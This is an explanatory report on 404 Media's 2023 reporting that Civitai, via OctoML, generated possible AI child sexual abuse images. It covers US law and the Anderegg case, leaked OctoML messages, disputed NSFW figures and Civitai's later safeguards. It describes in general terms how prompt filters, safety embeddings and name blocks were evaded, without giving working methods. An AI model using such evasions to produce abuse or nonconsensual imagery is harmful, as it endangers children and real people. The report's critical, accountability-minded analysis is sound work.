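# 404 Media's 2023 reporting on Civitai and possible AI-generated child sexual abuse images

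## How Civitai made images, and the law on AI-generated abuse images

On 5 December 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Civitai, a website for sharing and running AI image models, had produced images that "could be categorized as child pornography". The quote is from a co-founder of OctoML, the company that ran the models for Civitai. 404 Media's podcast about the investigation, *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, attributes the quote to internal chats on the workplace messaging service Slack. Within days OctoML dropped Civitai as a customer.

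Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, had launched it about a year earlier, in November 2022, and by its own count it drew 10 million visitors a month. It had raised $5.1 million in a round led by the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML, a University of Washington spin-off that ran other companies' AI models, had raised $132 million. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* gives the name of the service Civitai relied on as OctoAI. 404 Media was younger than both companies. Four journalists who had worked at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, started it in August 2023.

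404 Media had reported on Civitai before its December story. Earlier that autumn, its reporters described people using the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* covered both this use and the site's new venture funding. A feature called bounties let users request a model that could reproduce a particular style or real person. Whoever supplied the best one earned a virtual currency that users could buy with real money. Civitai otherwise depended on volunteers making whatever models they liked, but bounties let users pay for models the site lacked. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces Bounties for Nonconsensual Images of Real People* found that many of the requests were for models of celebrities and social media influencers, almost all of them women, and that at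 least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

### From prompt to picture

Nearly everything on Civitai starts from a base model, a general image generator that other people adapt. Stable Diffusion, the best-known one that anyone can download, learned from a very large collection of captioned pictures. When a user types a prompt, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step to move towards a picture that fits the prompt.

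Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of pictures, so that the model leans towards a style, a subject or a person. A full fine-tune produces a new file as big as the original, while a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) gets much of the same effect from a small add-on file. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in such a table, W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, whereas a B of 1,000 by 8 and an A of 8 by 1,000 hold 16,000 in total. Files that small take little computing power to train and are easy to share. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a legal paper for the publication Lawfare, explains that the subject of a LoRA can be a fictional character,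 a living person, a pose or a drawing style.

In late 2023, an image made on Civitai's own site began with one of these volunteers uploading a fine-tuned model or a LoRA. Civitai could see the file, its description and its sample pictures, and could take it down. It could not learn much from these about the images people would make, because a file's output also depends on the prompt and on the other models a user combines with it. The volunteer knew even less about how the file was later used. Each model's page showed how many images people had made with it, but that number did not show what was in them.

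Next a user picked the model and typed a prompt. Civitai received the prompt before any image existed, so it had the first chance to refuse. It passed the request to OctoML, which generated the image on servers rented from Amazon. OctoML's systems handled both the prompt and the finished image, so it could have blocked either one. Cloud providers do not ordinarily look at what their customers compute. In practice, Amazon could have cut off OctoML's account, but that would have been a blunt way to stop one image. The finished image went back through Civitai, which had a second chance to check it before it reached the user. The user could then keep it or post it for others to see.

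Users were generating 3 million images a day, or about 35 every second, by the company's count in Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*. Staff could not review all of these by eye, so any check on every image had to be automatic. An earlier figure, drawn from 50,000 images, put 60 percent of Civitai's content in the NSFW category. In the same interview, the company replied that less than 20 percent of "posted content" was what it would call PG-13 or above. That may well be right, but it leaves out images that users generated and never posted, and a person making illegal material has good reason not to post it.

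None of these checks apply if the user downloads the model and runs it on a home computer, because the prompt never leaves that computer and no company handles the picture. Pfefferkorn notes that ordinary consumer hardware is enough. The licences of such models often forbid pornographic or illegal uses, but their makers cannot thoroughly enforce these terms or recall a file once it has been downloaded. The first diffusion models came out with few safety controls, and people kept using versions of them after the developers released more restricted ones.

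Civitai faced the same problem as a host in May 2025, when it banned models of real people but could not recall the copies users had already downloaded. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Users saved copies before the removal and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing site. 404 Media later found them there, as its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports.

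### What counts as abuse material in US law

The OctoML co-founder's wording was hedged, and American law gives good reason for that. Two federal laws can cover computer-generated images, and they rest on different grounds.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of Title 18, defines "child pornography", the statute's term for what most people now call child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. A picture of sexually explicit conduct qualifies if its production involved a real minor, or if someone created or altered it so that an identifiable real minor appears to be taking part. A computer-generated image also qualifies if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, meaning an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The "indistinguishable" category does not cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings.

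On this wording, a photorealistic image could be illegal even if no child was involved in making it, though it is unclear whether the Constitution allows this. In 1996 Congress banned sexually explicit images that "appear to be" of a minor, and the Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect real CSAM because making it abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm, whereas a wholly virtual image has no such victim.

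The Court also rejected the government's other arguments. The government argued that offenders might use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court answered that the state cannot ban speech for adults because it may reach a child. It found only a remote connection between the images and any later abuse by people who viewed them. The government also said that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court thought virtual images were more likely to replace real ones, since few producers would risk prison for something a computer could supply. Even if virtual images made real abuse harder to prosecute, the Court said, the government could not ban lawful speech to reach unlawful speech. The ruling left in place the ban on "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child, because nobody in the case had challenged it.

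Congress responded in 2003 by replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two, and three senators warned at the time that the new definition risked "crossing the constitutional line". No court had ruled on the point when she published in February 2024. She thinks this is probably because virtual images had never been realistic enough to meet the test. She also writes that, whether or not the new definition is upheld, a generated image loses protection if it depicts an actual, identifiable child or if the model that made it was trained on real abuse images.

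The same 2003 act created a second offence, section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including cartoons and drawings. Prosecutors need not show that the minor exists, but they must prove obscenity under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973). The work as a whole must appeal to prurient interest by community standards, depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Proving this takes more work than an ordinary CSAM case, which may be why prosecutors seldom used the section. On 20 December 2023, two weeks after the 404 Media story, Pfefferkorn searched a legal database and found 138 decisions citing section 1466A,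 against 7,475 citing the main child pornography statute.

An OctoML employee who opened a worrying picture that month could not have settled its legal status by looking at it. That status could depend on whether the generated figure, which has no actual age, passed for under 18, whether an ordinary person would take the image for a photograph or it was plainly a cartoon, whether the user had applied a LoRA of a real child, and whether a jury would find the image obscene. The word "knowingly" is also awkward to apply when one person types a prompt, another company's software draws the image and perhaps nobody looks at it. "Could be categorized as" was about as much as a non-lawyer could responsibly say. Online platforms must by law report CSAM they find on their services, and Pfefferkorn expected them to report everything and leave these distinctions to the authorities.

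### The Anderegg case

The leading test of how these laws apply to AI images is the case of Steven Anderegg, of Holmen, Wisconsin. The Justice Department announced charges against him in May 2024 and said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The government alleges that he ran a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion on his own laptop rather than using a company's service, made photorealistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. He came to notice because Instagram's owner, Meta, spotted the message in October 2023 and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

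Despite the department's slogan, all four counts (production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession) rest on the obscenity statute, so the "indistinguishable" clause is not at issue. The trial judge dismissed the possession count and kept the others. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

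The full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court made an exception for CSAM to protect the children in the pictures. In Anderegg's case, the government conceded that the images showed no actual child, so the exception did not directly apply.

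The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also refused to limit the case to obscenity involving adults, because its reasoning depended on where the material was kept rather than on its content. The government's remaining arguments were that virtual images could aid grooming, make abuse seem normal, feed the market and hamper prosecutions, but the Supreme Court had already considered these dangers in 2002. That Court had left room for proof of a stronger link between virtual images and abuse, and the government brought no new evidence of one. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a ruling from before such technology existed, but did so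 because lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent.

The decision is narrow. It binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, it concerns possession at home, and it leaves in place the production, distribution and transfer counts against Anderegg. It would give little protection to a business that makes images on rented servers and sends them to customers, because the *Stanley* right has never covered selling or sending obscene material. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit had already upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, holding that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

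Lee also wrote a separate opinion, joined by one of the two other judges, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. He raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators, and if models learn from images of real abuse, demand for their output might increase demand for such images, which was the concern behind *Osborne*. The record was too thin to decide that. In November, Calvert (2026) also argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. No further step in the Anderegg case seems to have become public by early December 2026.

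## What the leaked OctoML documents showed

Emanuel Maiberg based 404 Media's article of 5 December on internal OctoML documents and Slack messages leaked to the site. The co-founder's remark about "child pornography" comes from one of those messages, which described what one of Civitai's most popular models had produced from a short prompt that the co-founder considered fairly innocent. The co-founder called the result "unethical/shocking content". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) quotes the message and adds that the model was the third most downloaded on Civitai and had the label "pretty SFW model" ("safe for work").

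"Innocent" seems to have meant that the prompt asked for nothing sexual. In some ways this was a harder problem for OctoML than users who set out to make abuse material, because an input filter can block a bad request but can't detect a harmful image produced by a harmless prompt.

Reporters at 404 Media read several prompts in which Civitai users tried to get sexual images of minors, and others in which users tried to get sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Engadget's summary of the article, internal communications showed that OctoML knew about the images of real people.

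Employees debated the legal risk this created for the company, but they had little guidance because the law was unsettled. According to the automated news digest Best of AI, OctoML decided to keep working for Civitai but stop advertising the relationship.

OctoML had publicized its work with Civitai earlier in the year. When it launched its OctoAI service, it presented Civitai as a customer with "a strong and engaged community of users" and called the pilot tests "exceedingly positive". SiliconANGLE (2023) covered the launch on 14 June, and OctoML promoted the service to its reporter partly on the basis that customers could bring their own custom models. Civitai needed that feature, which also meant that OctoML would be running thousands of models made by strangers.

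OctoML's decision to keep the contract but drop the publicity reflects worse on the company than anything else in the story, but it does not prove that managers believed they were producing abuse images. Embarrassment alone could explain it, since many companies would rather not advertise a customer known for legal pornography.

### What the reporters saw

In its follow-up article, 404 Media says its reporters viewed Slack chats, "other material" and users' prompts, but it does not say they viewed any of the images. They had good reason not to, since knowingly possessing such an image can be a crime. The claim that OctoML's servers made a possible abuse image therefore depends on the co-founder's description of it.

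That description is fairly good evidence, because the co-founder knew the system, was writing privately to colleagues, and had no obvious motive to make the company's product sound worse than it was. But the message leaves out the details that would determine whether the picture was legal.

The prompts are strong evidence of what some users wanted but weaker evidence of what they got. 404 Media writes that the prompts "attempted to generate this material". Some attempts probably succeeded, because OctoML added its filter for sexual images only after the article came out, but 404 Media does not match any particular prompt to an image.

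These two findings are easy to confuse. The co-founder reported a result that nobody had asked for. The prompts are requests, and nobody has described their results. The follow-up says that Civitai users "were generating images" of the kind mentioned in the chats, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the co-founder had seen the result of a deliberate request. It does not estimate how often either thing happened.

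Public research separate from the leak provides evidence of sexual images of real people on Civitai. For *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (2024), Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected data on every model and image shared on the site up to 15 December 2023, a total of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images. They used ChatGPT to extract real people's names and occupations from the descriptions of models built to imitate someone. Models of actresses alone accounted for 50,843 posted images, and Civitai's own system had labelled 9.73 percent of these, or nearly 5,000, as NSFW. The site's policy forbade showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". Wei and colleagues did not try to count images of minors.

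### How a model can produce this unasked

A diffusion model learns which visual features go with which words, rather than storing pictures to copy from. It can combine features that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned what children look like from ordinary photographs, and what nudity looks like from adult pornography, can therefore generate child sexual abuse images without having been trained on any, although some training collections did contain real ones.

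That explains why a model can do it, but not why it would when the prompt is innocent. A prompt of a few words leaves nearly everything in the picture unspecified, including what people are wearing. The model fills in whatever was common in its training, which can include nudity after fine-tuning on enough adult pictures.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, tested these defaults on the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai. They prompted each model with a single neutral word for an adult woman, then one for an adult man, using the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Plain Stable Diffusion's images also differed by sex, but less starkly than those from the popular models derived from it. The test shows that popular models can add nudity when the prompt doesn't mention it. However,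 it covered only adults, and Wagner and Cetinic chose the models by their rank in January 2025, so the ten may not include the one in the co-founder's message.

A label such as "pretty SFW" offers limited protection, partly because of how hobbyists build these models. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, described the process to Goldman in an interview for the technology site VentureBeat, which the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. People trained models on human anatomy to make pornography, found that the results were also better at faces or anime, and merged them with other models. A model meant for portraits can therefore inherit a good deal from pornographic ones. Maier also said that anatomical concepts overlap inside a model, so handling one body part badly can spoil another. He saw this as a reason to tolerate the adult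 models, but the same overlap makes it difficult to prevent sexual content when users haven't asked for it.

Training captions are another route. Makers of small add-on models rarely write captions by hand, and many use automatic taggers whose vocabulary comes from an anime image board with many sexual terms. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models. Among those with readable training captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and roughly 5.6 percent had terms that usually refer to sexualised minors. A maker who never read the captions might not know these terms were there.

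Adult content from unlabelled models appears to have been routine, based on Wei and colleagues' figures. Models that Civitai had not flagged as NSFW produced 88.4 percent of the posted images classed as NSFW. The researchers also ran users' prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for unsafe content, and it flagged the prompts behind 41.9 percent of those images. Up to half of all the NSFW images therefore had no warning from either the model's flag or the prompt. The true share may be lower, because the researchers had prompts for only 1.5 million of the 2.7 million images and the tool will have missed some sexual wording. These figures make the co-founder's account easy to believe, but they don't confirm what the co-founder saw.

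In its safety centre, Civitai prohibited "all sexual depictions of minors", promised to ban anyone who uploaded them, and said it used Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition, to flag violations. Maier told Goldman that half the staff worked on moderation. But the company described the scanning as a check on uploaded content, so a picture that a user generated but did not upload might never be scanned. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 December that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, had singled out Civitai as lacking safety measures against making images of children.

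### Maier's reply and the disputed percentages

In the interview, Maier called 404 Media's coverage often misleading but did not address the co-founder's message. Maier's specific complaint was about how much of the site was adult material. That share does not establish whether any images depicted minors, but it affects how often OctoML's systems were handling sexual content.

Goldman reports that Maier objected to 404 Media's figure of 60 percent NSFW because it dated from June 2023, when the on-site generator was still in internal testing. The generator launched publicly in September, and by December users were making as many images in 24 minutes as the old sample held. The company preferred its own figure of under 20 percent of "posted content".

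The old sample could be misleading because testers may behave differently from the public, or because habits may have changed by December. Its size is not much of a weakness, since a random sample of 50,000 images would be accurate to within about half a percentage point.

Wagner and Cetinic's data can be used to check the second possibility. They collected records of 40,630,560 images posted between November 2022 and December 2024, including Civitai's rating of each image. The ratings loosely follow the American film system, from PG to X, with an extra XXX level, and Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG as NSFW. By that measure, the NSFW share was 50.5 percent in June 2023 and 56.0 percent in December. It had risen since the tests, so Maier's complaint about their date does not help Civitai much. Over the longer period, the share rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to more than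 60 percent in February 2024 and about 80 percent at the end of that year.

The company's own figure looks less accurate. The next film rating above PG is PG-13, so "PG-13 or above" and "above PG" should describe the same images, yet the company's count is under 20 percent and the researchers' is 56 percent. Wagner and Cetinic warn that automatic classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, and women outnumbered men on the site by about six to one. But almost two-thirds of the flagged images would have to be mistakes to bring 56 percent down to 20. Civitai may also have re-rated older images before the researchers collected the data, in which case the December figure would not reliably show what the company was seeing at the time.

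Another possibility is that "posted content" included models, or mainly meant them. Most models on Civitai were for characters, people or art styles, and few carried an adult label. The published figures vary a great deal with what each source counted:

| What the source counted | Test for adult content | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, June 2023 | NSFW | 60% | 404 Media's figure, in Goldman |
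| "Posted content", December 2023 | "PG-13" or above | under 20% | Civitai, in Goldman |
| Images posted in December 2023 | Civitai rating above PG | 56.0% | Wagner and Cetinic |
| All images posted to 15 December 2023 | At least one NSFW-themed tag | 72.05% | Wei and colleagues |
| Prompts attached to those images | OpenAI's moderation tool | 27.24% | Wei and colleagues |
| All models posted to 15 December 2023 | At least one NSFW-themed tag | 16.97% | Wei and colleagues |
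| The same models | Civitai's own NSFW flag | 8.75% | Wei and colleagues |

Both figures for models are under 20 percent, so Maier's company was right if it was counting models. But that number is a poor guide to how many images were adult, because most adult images came from models without the flag.

The 72 percent estimate is probably too high. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common image tags into themes, then corrected the results by hand. Their NSFW theme includes "sexy attire" as well as "nudity", and one such tag was enough to put an image in the category. Wagner and Cetinic's 56 percent is the better estimate for December 2023, though it also includes images that few people would call pornographic. In 2025, 404 Media made a stronger claim. Its *Emanuel Maiberg* page lists an article whose summary says that "the vast majority of images on Civitai were pornographic".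 Counting all images rated above PG is not enough to establish that.

The researchers' figures cover only images that people chose to post. Wagner and Cetinic found that an average of 21,347 were posted a day in December 2023, about 0.7 percent of the 3 million that Civitai said its users were generating daily. *Civiverse* (2024), an earlier dataset by Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, shows that some posted images were made elsewhere and uploaded, so the share of generated images that were posted was even smaller. Outsiders could not tell whether the other 99 percent were tamer than the posted images or much worse. OctoML's systems processed every request, so a leak from OctoML could reveal things that public data could not. If the 50,000 images from June came from the pilot tests, as Maier's objection implies, the figure Maier dismissed may be the only one in the dispute that covers generated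 images.

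## What Civitai and OctoML changed

Both companies changed the image generator within days of 404 Media's article, and by the end of the week they had stopped working together. Most of what is known about those days comes from 404 Media's follow-up article, which its reporters updated as events developed.

### 5 to 9 December 2023

On 5 December, the day the article came out, Civitai added two checks to its generator. One was an embedding, a small file applied along with the prompt, meant to keep children out of sexual images. The other blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget.

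On Thursday 404 Media tested the name block and still got sexual images of celebrities the block did not cover. OctoML's own filter should have stopped those pictures, so it can't have been running yet. At 9:32 pm Eastern time that evening or the next, a Civitai community manager, Faeia, told users on Discord that OctoML had begun filtering every image it made for the site. Faeia suggested that anyone whose picture OctoML had blocked "unfairly" should contact the company, and linked to its contact form. Civitai put the same link on a page explaining the filter, where it also said it was looking for another provider "who believes in the open source way".

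According to an update on that page by Saturday morning, 9 December, Civitai had found "a new potential inference partner" (inference means running a trained model), and NSFW images might return the next day. That Saturday, OctoML told 404 Media that it had decided to "terminate our business relationship with Civitai", in line with its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

Civitai seems to have looked for a new provider because OctoML had blocked sexual images, before the public knew that OctoML was leaving. 404 Media's article opens by presenting the call for complaints as a response to the termination, but the messages it quotes are all about the filter, and the reporters added OctoML's statement in a later update. The two companies' private communications are unknown, and Civitai declined to comment.

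### The embedding

An image model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers before it starts on the picture. An embedding is an extra list of this kind, trained to represent a subject or a look. Many generators also accept a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. At each step, the model makes one prediction for the prompt and another for the negative prompt, then shifts the picture towards the first and away from the second. Safety embeddings usually go in the negative prompt, so that each step moves the picture away from the subject they represent.

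Civitai already offered an optional embedding, Safe Helper, for users who wanted less explicit pictures. The new embedding, Safe Helper (Minor), was mandatory. Civitai's system added it whenever it detected "a mature theme or keyword" in the prompt.

The main weakness of Civitai's first safeguard is that a prompt with nothing sexual in it would not set off the embedding. The OctoML co-founder had described a harmful picture generated from a fairly innocent prompt, so the safeguard did little about the case behind 404 Media's headline.

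When the embedding was active, it altered the request rather than refusing it. Civitai said the file prevented the model from generating children, or pushed it away from doing so "as much as possible within the current parameters of the technology". A fine-tuned model or a LoRA can counteract that push, and nothing automatically checked the finished picture. Outsiders could not safely measure how often the embedding failed, because each failure would have produced a possible abuse image.

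The embedding's page had a public counter. An archived copy from 8:30 pm GMT on 5 December shows that Civitai had by then applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million images. That is 47 percent of the 3 million images Civitai claimed to generate each day.

This figure can't be used to check Maier's claim that under 20 percent of the site's content was adult. Maier's figure covered only posted content. A keyword can also appear in a harmless prompt, and "mature" may have included violence.

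No one outside Civitai knows when the counter started, either. At 3 million images a day, reaching 1.4 million would take just over 11 hours even if every prompt triggered the embedding, so Civitai had probably switched it on by about 9:20 am GMT, the middle of the night in America. One user wrote on 5 December that they had noticed it "last night". Civitai may well have acted before the article appeared, perhaps because reporters had asked it for comment. If the counter started 24 hours before the archived copy was made, about half of all images had triggered the embedding. A share as low as 20 percent would mean the counter started 56 hours before the copy, on 3 December. The higher share seems more likely, but it measures suspicious prompts, not pornographic pictures. The counter was gone from Civitai's page by the time 404 Media wrote its follow-up.

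### The name block and OctoML's filter

The name block also worked by checking the prompt. In 404 Media's tests, it stopped requests for two very famous singers but allowed requests for less protected celebrities. Any list of names will miss some people, including private individuals nobody thought to add. The block also fails when a user applies a LoRA of someone without typing that person's name. Civitai continued to host such models until it banned them in May 2025.

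The block was weak even for the listed names. *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop*, a spring 2024 article by 404 Media, describes it as trivial to bypass with a kind of wording that had already worked on a Microsoft image tool. The workaround worked on Civitai for four months, until 8 April 2024, and stopped after the reporters asked the company about it. A Civitai spokesperson replied that there were "no out-of-the-box solutions" and that the company's machine-learning team worked entirely on curbing workarounds.

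OctoML's filter was much less selective and blocked all sexual images, including legal ones of adults. A simple request for adult nudity now returned an error that named OctoML. Faeia called the filter "very conservative" and expected it to also block "perfectly safe images". According to Civitai's messages, OctoML blocked the image rather than the prompt, so the filter probably checked generated images. If so, it was the only December measure that could have caught the picture in the co-founder's message.

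Blocking all sexual content also meant OctoML didn't have to judge age, which is harder for software. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, said its detectors of sexual content were around 95 percent accurate and its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024).

The filter removed a large part of what people came to Civitai for. "Having NSFW content made Civitai unique," one user complained under the explanation of the filter. "Now it's like any other." The filter was that week's strictest safeguard, but it ended with the contract because it ran on OctoML's side and Civitai could escape it by changing suppliers.

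### After OctoML

Civitai did not name the partner it had found on 9 December, and no public source seems to identify it. The best-documented later supplier is Salad, which pays people, mostly gamers, in gift cards and other rewards for the use of their idle graphics processors (GPUs). Civitai may already have known of Salad, since Maier had discussed image generation with its founder, Bob Miles, on LinkedIn in October 2023. Civitai told 404 Media in 2024 that Salad handled "a portion" of its images, depending on the time of day, and that it used several providers, so more than one supplier appears to have replaced OctoML.

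In an undated endorsement on Salad's website, Maier describes "switching" to the company and generating 10 million images a day on more than 600 consumer GPUs. That is over three times the output Civitai claimed in December 2023, so losing OctoML did not limit the generator's output for long.

Gamers whose computers run Salad's jobs know very little about the images they are making. Salad tells them that it isolates each job from the rest of the computer and wipes the images afterwards. Its moderators said that adult work was off by default, but 404 Media's reporter found it switched on after signing up, and PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* also describes it as on by default. 404 Media found no evidence that Salad's network had made nonconsensual images, though it considered this possible. OctoML's employees had seen a disturbing result and argued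 about it, but gamers can't object to images that are wiped before they see them.

OctoML renamed itself OctoAI in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia bought it that September. GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI* cites a reported price of about $165 million, or possibly more than $250 million with incentives to keep staff. Investors had valued the company at around $900 million in 2021. One of them put its annual revenue in the "significant single-digit millions", so dropping a customer that made 3 million images a day probably mattered to the business. Nothing suggests that the Civitai affair led to the sale. BigDATAwire (2024) quotes a letter telling customers that their access would end on 31 October, and AI Engineer's *OctoAI* confirms that the service closed then. It also lists OctoAI's former chief executive, Luis Ceze, as an Nvidia vice-president.

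### What Civitai reported to Thorn

In April 2024 Civitai joined Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies in a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, runs the scheme with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. The companies promise to consider child safety when they develop, deploy and maintain models, and to report on their progress. They answer a survey, and Thorn compares the answers with the promises but does not audit the answers.

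The first report, in July 2024, shows that Civitai still had no automatic filter on finished pictures seven months after the leak. It checked prompts with a keyword list and with software that also considered a user's earlier prompts. Human reviewers looked at whatever these flagged, and users who seemed to be seeking abuse images got a warning. Civitai had sent NCMEC 72 reports in the first half of the year but could not tell Thorn how many concerned generated images and how many concerned uploads. According to Thorn (2025), Civitai had made no further progress by October, citing other priorities. Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024) again lists the output filter as missing.

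*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) describes software, in place by January 2025, that scanned every image made on Civitai for signs of minors and for sexual content. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) extends the figures to April 2025. The totals below start in April 2024, when Civitai joined.

| Civitai's answers | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
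|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scan of finished images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that broke the child-safety rules | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| AI-generated CSAM detected at the generator | over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| Models built to make such images, found and removed | 5 to 10 a month | 183 | 258 |

Civitai told Portnoff that the 252,511 prompts were 0.027 percent of all requests. That implies about 935 million requests in a little over nine months, or roughly 3.3 million a day. This rate fits the 3 million images a day claimed in 2023. It also fits Maier's figure of 10 million images a day for Salad if a request typically produced three images.

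Other numbers are less reassuring. Civitai reported 1,262,555 warnings to users in January and 1,691,460 in April, both exactly five times the number of violating prompts. Civitai said that warnings come earlier in the process than the final judgement on a prompt. That would explain why there were more warnings than violating prompts, but it is unlikely to explain a ratio of exactly five both times, so somebody probably calculated one figure from the other. The running total of blocked attempts to upload abusive models fell from over 400 in October to 380 in April. A running total should not fall, but Civitai had said between those dates that it was changing how it tracked the attempts.

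The count of detected images is also hard to interpret. Between January and April, Civitai counted almost 86,000 more violating prompts but only 13 more detected images, even though it had just introduced a scan that should have found more. The input filter may have blocked nearly all violating prompts before any images were generated, or the scan may have missed many images. The January figure may also be too broad, since Civitai gave the same number, 178, for detections on the whole site.

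The number of reports a company sends to NCMEC depends heavily on its policy. Invoke, a smaller image-generation service in the same scheme, had reported all 3,302 of its violating prompts by April 2025. Civitai had about a hundred times as many such prompts but reported only pictures that a human reviewer had confirmed, so it sent 191 reports from its generator.

### A detector that is 75 to 80 percent accurate

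Civitai said the models behind its output scan were 75 to 80 percent accurate. It had given the same range in July 2024 for the models that checked images users supplied. It did not define accuracy in either case.

If the figure is the share of all images that the detector judges correctly, an error rate of 20 to 25 percent would mean 600,000 to 750,000 wrong judgements a day at 3 million images a day. Nearly all of them would be false alarms, because abuse images are a tiny fraction of the total. Civitai said human reviewers saw every flagged image. At five seconds each, reviewing 600,000 images would take more than 800 hours a day, or about a hundred full-time reviewers. Civitai reported hiring one employee and two contractors for its moderation tools that year, so this reading is implausible.

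Accuracy may instead mean the share of abuse images that the detector catches. In that case it would miss 20 to 25 of every 100, and the figure would not show how many false alarms it raises. Civitai may also have tested the detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures, which would be a poor guide to its performance on real traffic. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for events this rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would score above 99 percent. Thorn would need separate figures for missed images and false alarms, and Civitai supplied neither.

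### Semi-permeable membranes

Civitai's other main defence was to change the model itself. Portnoff traces the method to *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, a 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues. They called their add-ons "semi-permeable membranes" because each blocks one concept and lets others through.

A membrane resembles a very thin LoRA. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the LoRA described earlier adds 16,000 numbers, while a membrane adds one column and one row, or 2,000. Training teaches the model to treat a request for the unwanted concept as a request for something harmless. It also penalises changes to other concepts, so that the rest of the model keeps working. Because the membrane is separate, its makers can attach it to other models derived from the same base without retraining it. Civitai trained several membranes on different concepts and merged them.

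Lyu and colleagues also made a membrane's strength depend on how close the prompt comes to the forbidden concept. This helps preserve ordinary pictures, but if Civitai kept the feature, innocent prompts would get little protection, much as with the embedding. Civitai told Thorn that it used membranes to "ensure" that models on its servers did not produce AI-generated CSAM, but the 191 images it detected at the generator show that the membranes did not guarantee this.

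Civitai's protective membranes had no effect on downloaded models. Civitai attached them on its own servers when it generated a picture, but users who downloaded a model got the volunteer's original file. Thorn asked Civitai to build the same protection into downloadable models where necessary. By April 2025, Civitai had done this for one series of models and was testing it on others. It had taken down 282 models because they could produce abuse images, and had put 15 of them back with protections. It also restricted some models to on-site generation, which keeps the safeguards attached unless someone has an earlier copy.

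### What was still missing in April 2025

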